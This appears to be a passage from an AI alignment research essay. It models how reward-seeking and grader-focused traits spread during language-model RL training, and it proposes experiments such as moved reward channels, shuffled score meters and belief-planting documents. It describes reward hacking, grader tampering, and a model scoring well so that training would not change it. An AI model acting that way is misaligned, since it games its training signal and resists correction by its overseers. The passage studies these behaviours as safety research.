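In 1970, George Price published an equation for how selection changes the average of a trait. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies it to language models. If offspring inherit the trait unchanged, the change is

$$\Delta\bar z=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w},$$

where $z$ is the trait, $w$ is success and the bars mark averages. Suppose half of a model's answers mention the grader, and that these earn 0.6 on average while the rest earn 0.4. The covariance is 0.05 and the average reward is 0.5. If each answer's share of the next round is proportional to its reward, the share that mentions the grader rises by 0.1, from 50% to 60%. The trait spreads even if it does nothing to earn the reward and merely accompanies something that does. This is what the paper means by hitchhiking.

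Reward-seeking may have a particular advantage in varied training, because asking what the grader will check can help in every task, while a trick for one game is useless in the next. *Physics of RL* models this mathematically as a competition between reasoning about reward and task-specific methods. Reward-seeking can win if it starts out more effective or if the agent gets better at it faster. Progress in one task also carries over to similar ones.

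A simplified calculation shows why variety could matter. Suppose reward-seeking begins in one answer in 1,000. Within each task, training raises its log odds by 0.5 before the task's own methods catch up, and a tenth of that gain carries over to every other task. With $N$ tasks, the total gain in each is

$$0.5\left[1+0.1(N-1)\right].$$

With 10 tasks, the gain is 0.95 and reward-seeking stays below 0.3% of answers. With 200 tasks, the gain is 10.45 and reward-seeking reaches 97%. The calculation assumes that methods specific to one task do not carry over to other tasks at all, which is unlikely. It also gives the model more training as the number of tasks grows.

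The argument about variety would fit the trend in o3, though that trend comes from a single training run and Højmark and colleagues did not vary the range of tasks. Better measurements could help test the argument. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that quantifies the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. It is meant to give researchers a common basis for comparing and testing arguments that have mostly been made in words.

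Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of a family of motives that training could favour equally. For instance, a model that wanted to keep its present character might also try to score well so that training would not change it. Such a model would have a reason to protect its reward channel even if it did not value the score for its own sake.

Training could also make a mistaken boundary more common, even if nobody intended to reward it, because models that treat the grader as part of themselves might happen to score better. An increase in reward-seeking over a training run therefore doesn't by itself show which explanation is right.

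### Telling the two explanations apart

The most useful test is whether an agent protects its reward channel when it gains nothing by doing so. As with a tool, the channel would first have to become useless, because an agent has an ordinary incentive to guard a working one, as the agent with the diamonds did. An experimenter could train an agent whose score always passes through one file, then move the scoring to another file and let the agent confirm that the old one no longer affects anything. The agent could then save the old file from deletion only by giving up some reward. If only incentives matter, it should let the file be deleted. The experimenter would compare this with how the agent treats another file that had been just as useful but had never carried a score.

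Swapping the reward channels of two agents would test the same thing without a threat. Suppose each agent has always received its score through its own channel, and the experimenter then swaps the channels and tells both agents. Each agent gets one chance to raise the number in either channel. An agent that wants reward should choose the channel that now carries its reward. An agent that has come to treat its old channel as part of itself might choose that one, even though the other agent would benefit. To rule out confusion, the experimenter would first ask each agent which channel now carries its reward.

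For language models that never perceive their reward, an experimenter could add a score meter to the text as a counterpart to the rubber hand. The meter would not affect training. It would track the real rewards for some agents and show the same numbers in shuffled order for others. After training, the experimenter would switch the meter off permanently and test which agents would give up reward to stop someone deleting it. A difference between the groups would suggest that the match itself had mattered, as it does with synchronous stroking. But a matching meter is also more informative, so agents might protect it because it had been useful. Before the test, they would therefore need enough experience with the meter off to learn that it was no longer useful.

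The method of Højmark and colleagues offers an easier test. One copy of a model would learn from invented documents that its grader is part of the model, and another copy would learn that the grader is a separate program. Both sets of documents would describe the same rewards, access to the grader and chance of getting caught. If the copies tampered equally often, the belief about the boundary would seem to make no difference. If the first copy tampered more, the belief might matter, though that copy might also have concluded that it had permission to change its own parts. Both sets of documents would therefore have to state that tampering was forbidden.

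Africa and Ting, Zhong, and Højmark and colleagues did not run tests of this kind. Africa and Ting's models had nothing to guard, and Zhong's could influence their ratings but had no separate channel to protect. Højmark and colleagues came closest, since they changed a model's beliefs about its grader and measured what it then did, but those beliefs were about the grader's preferences.
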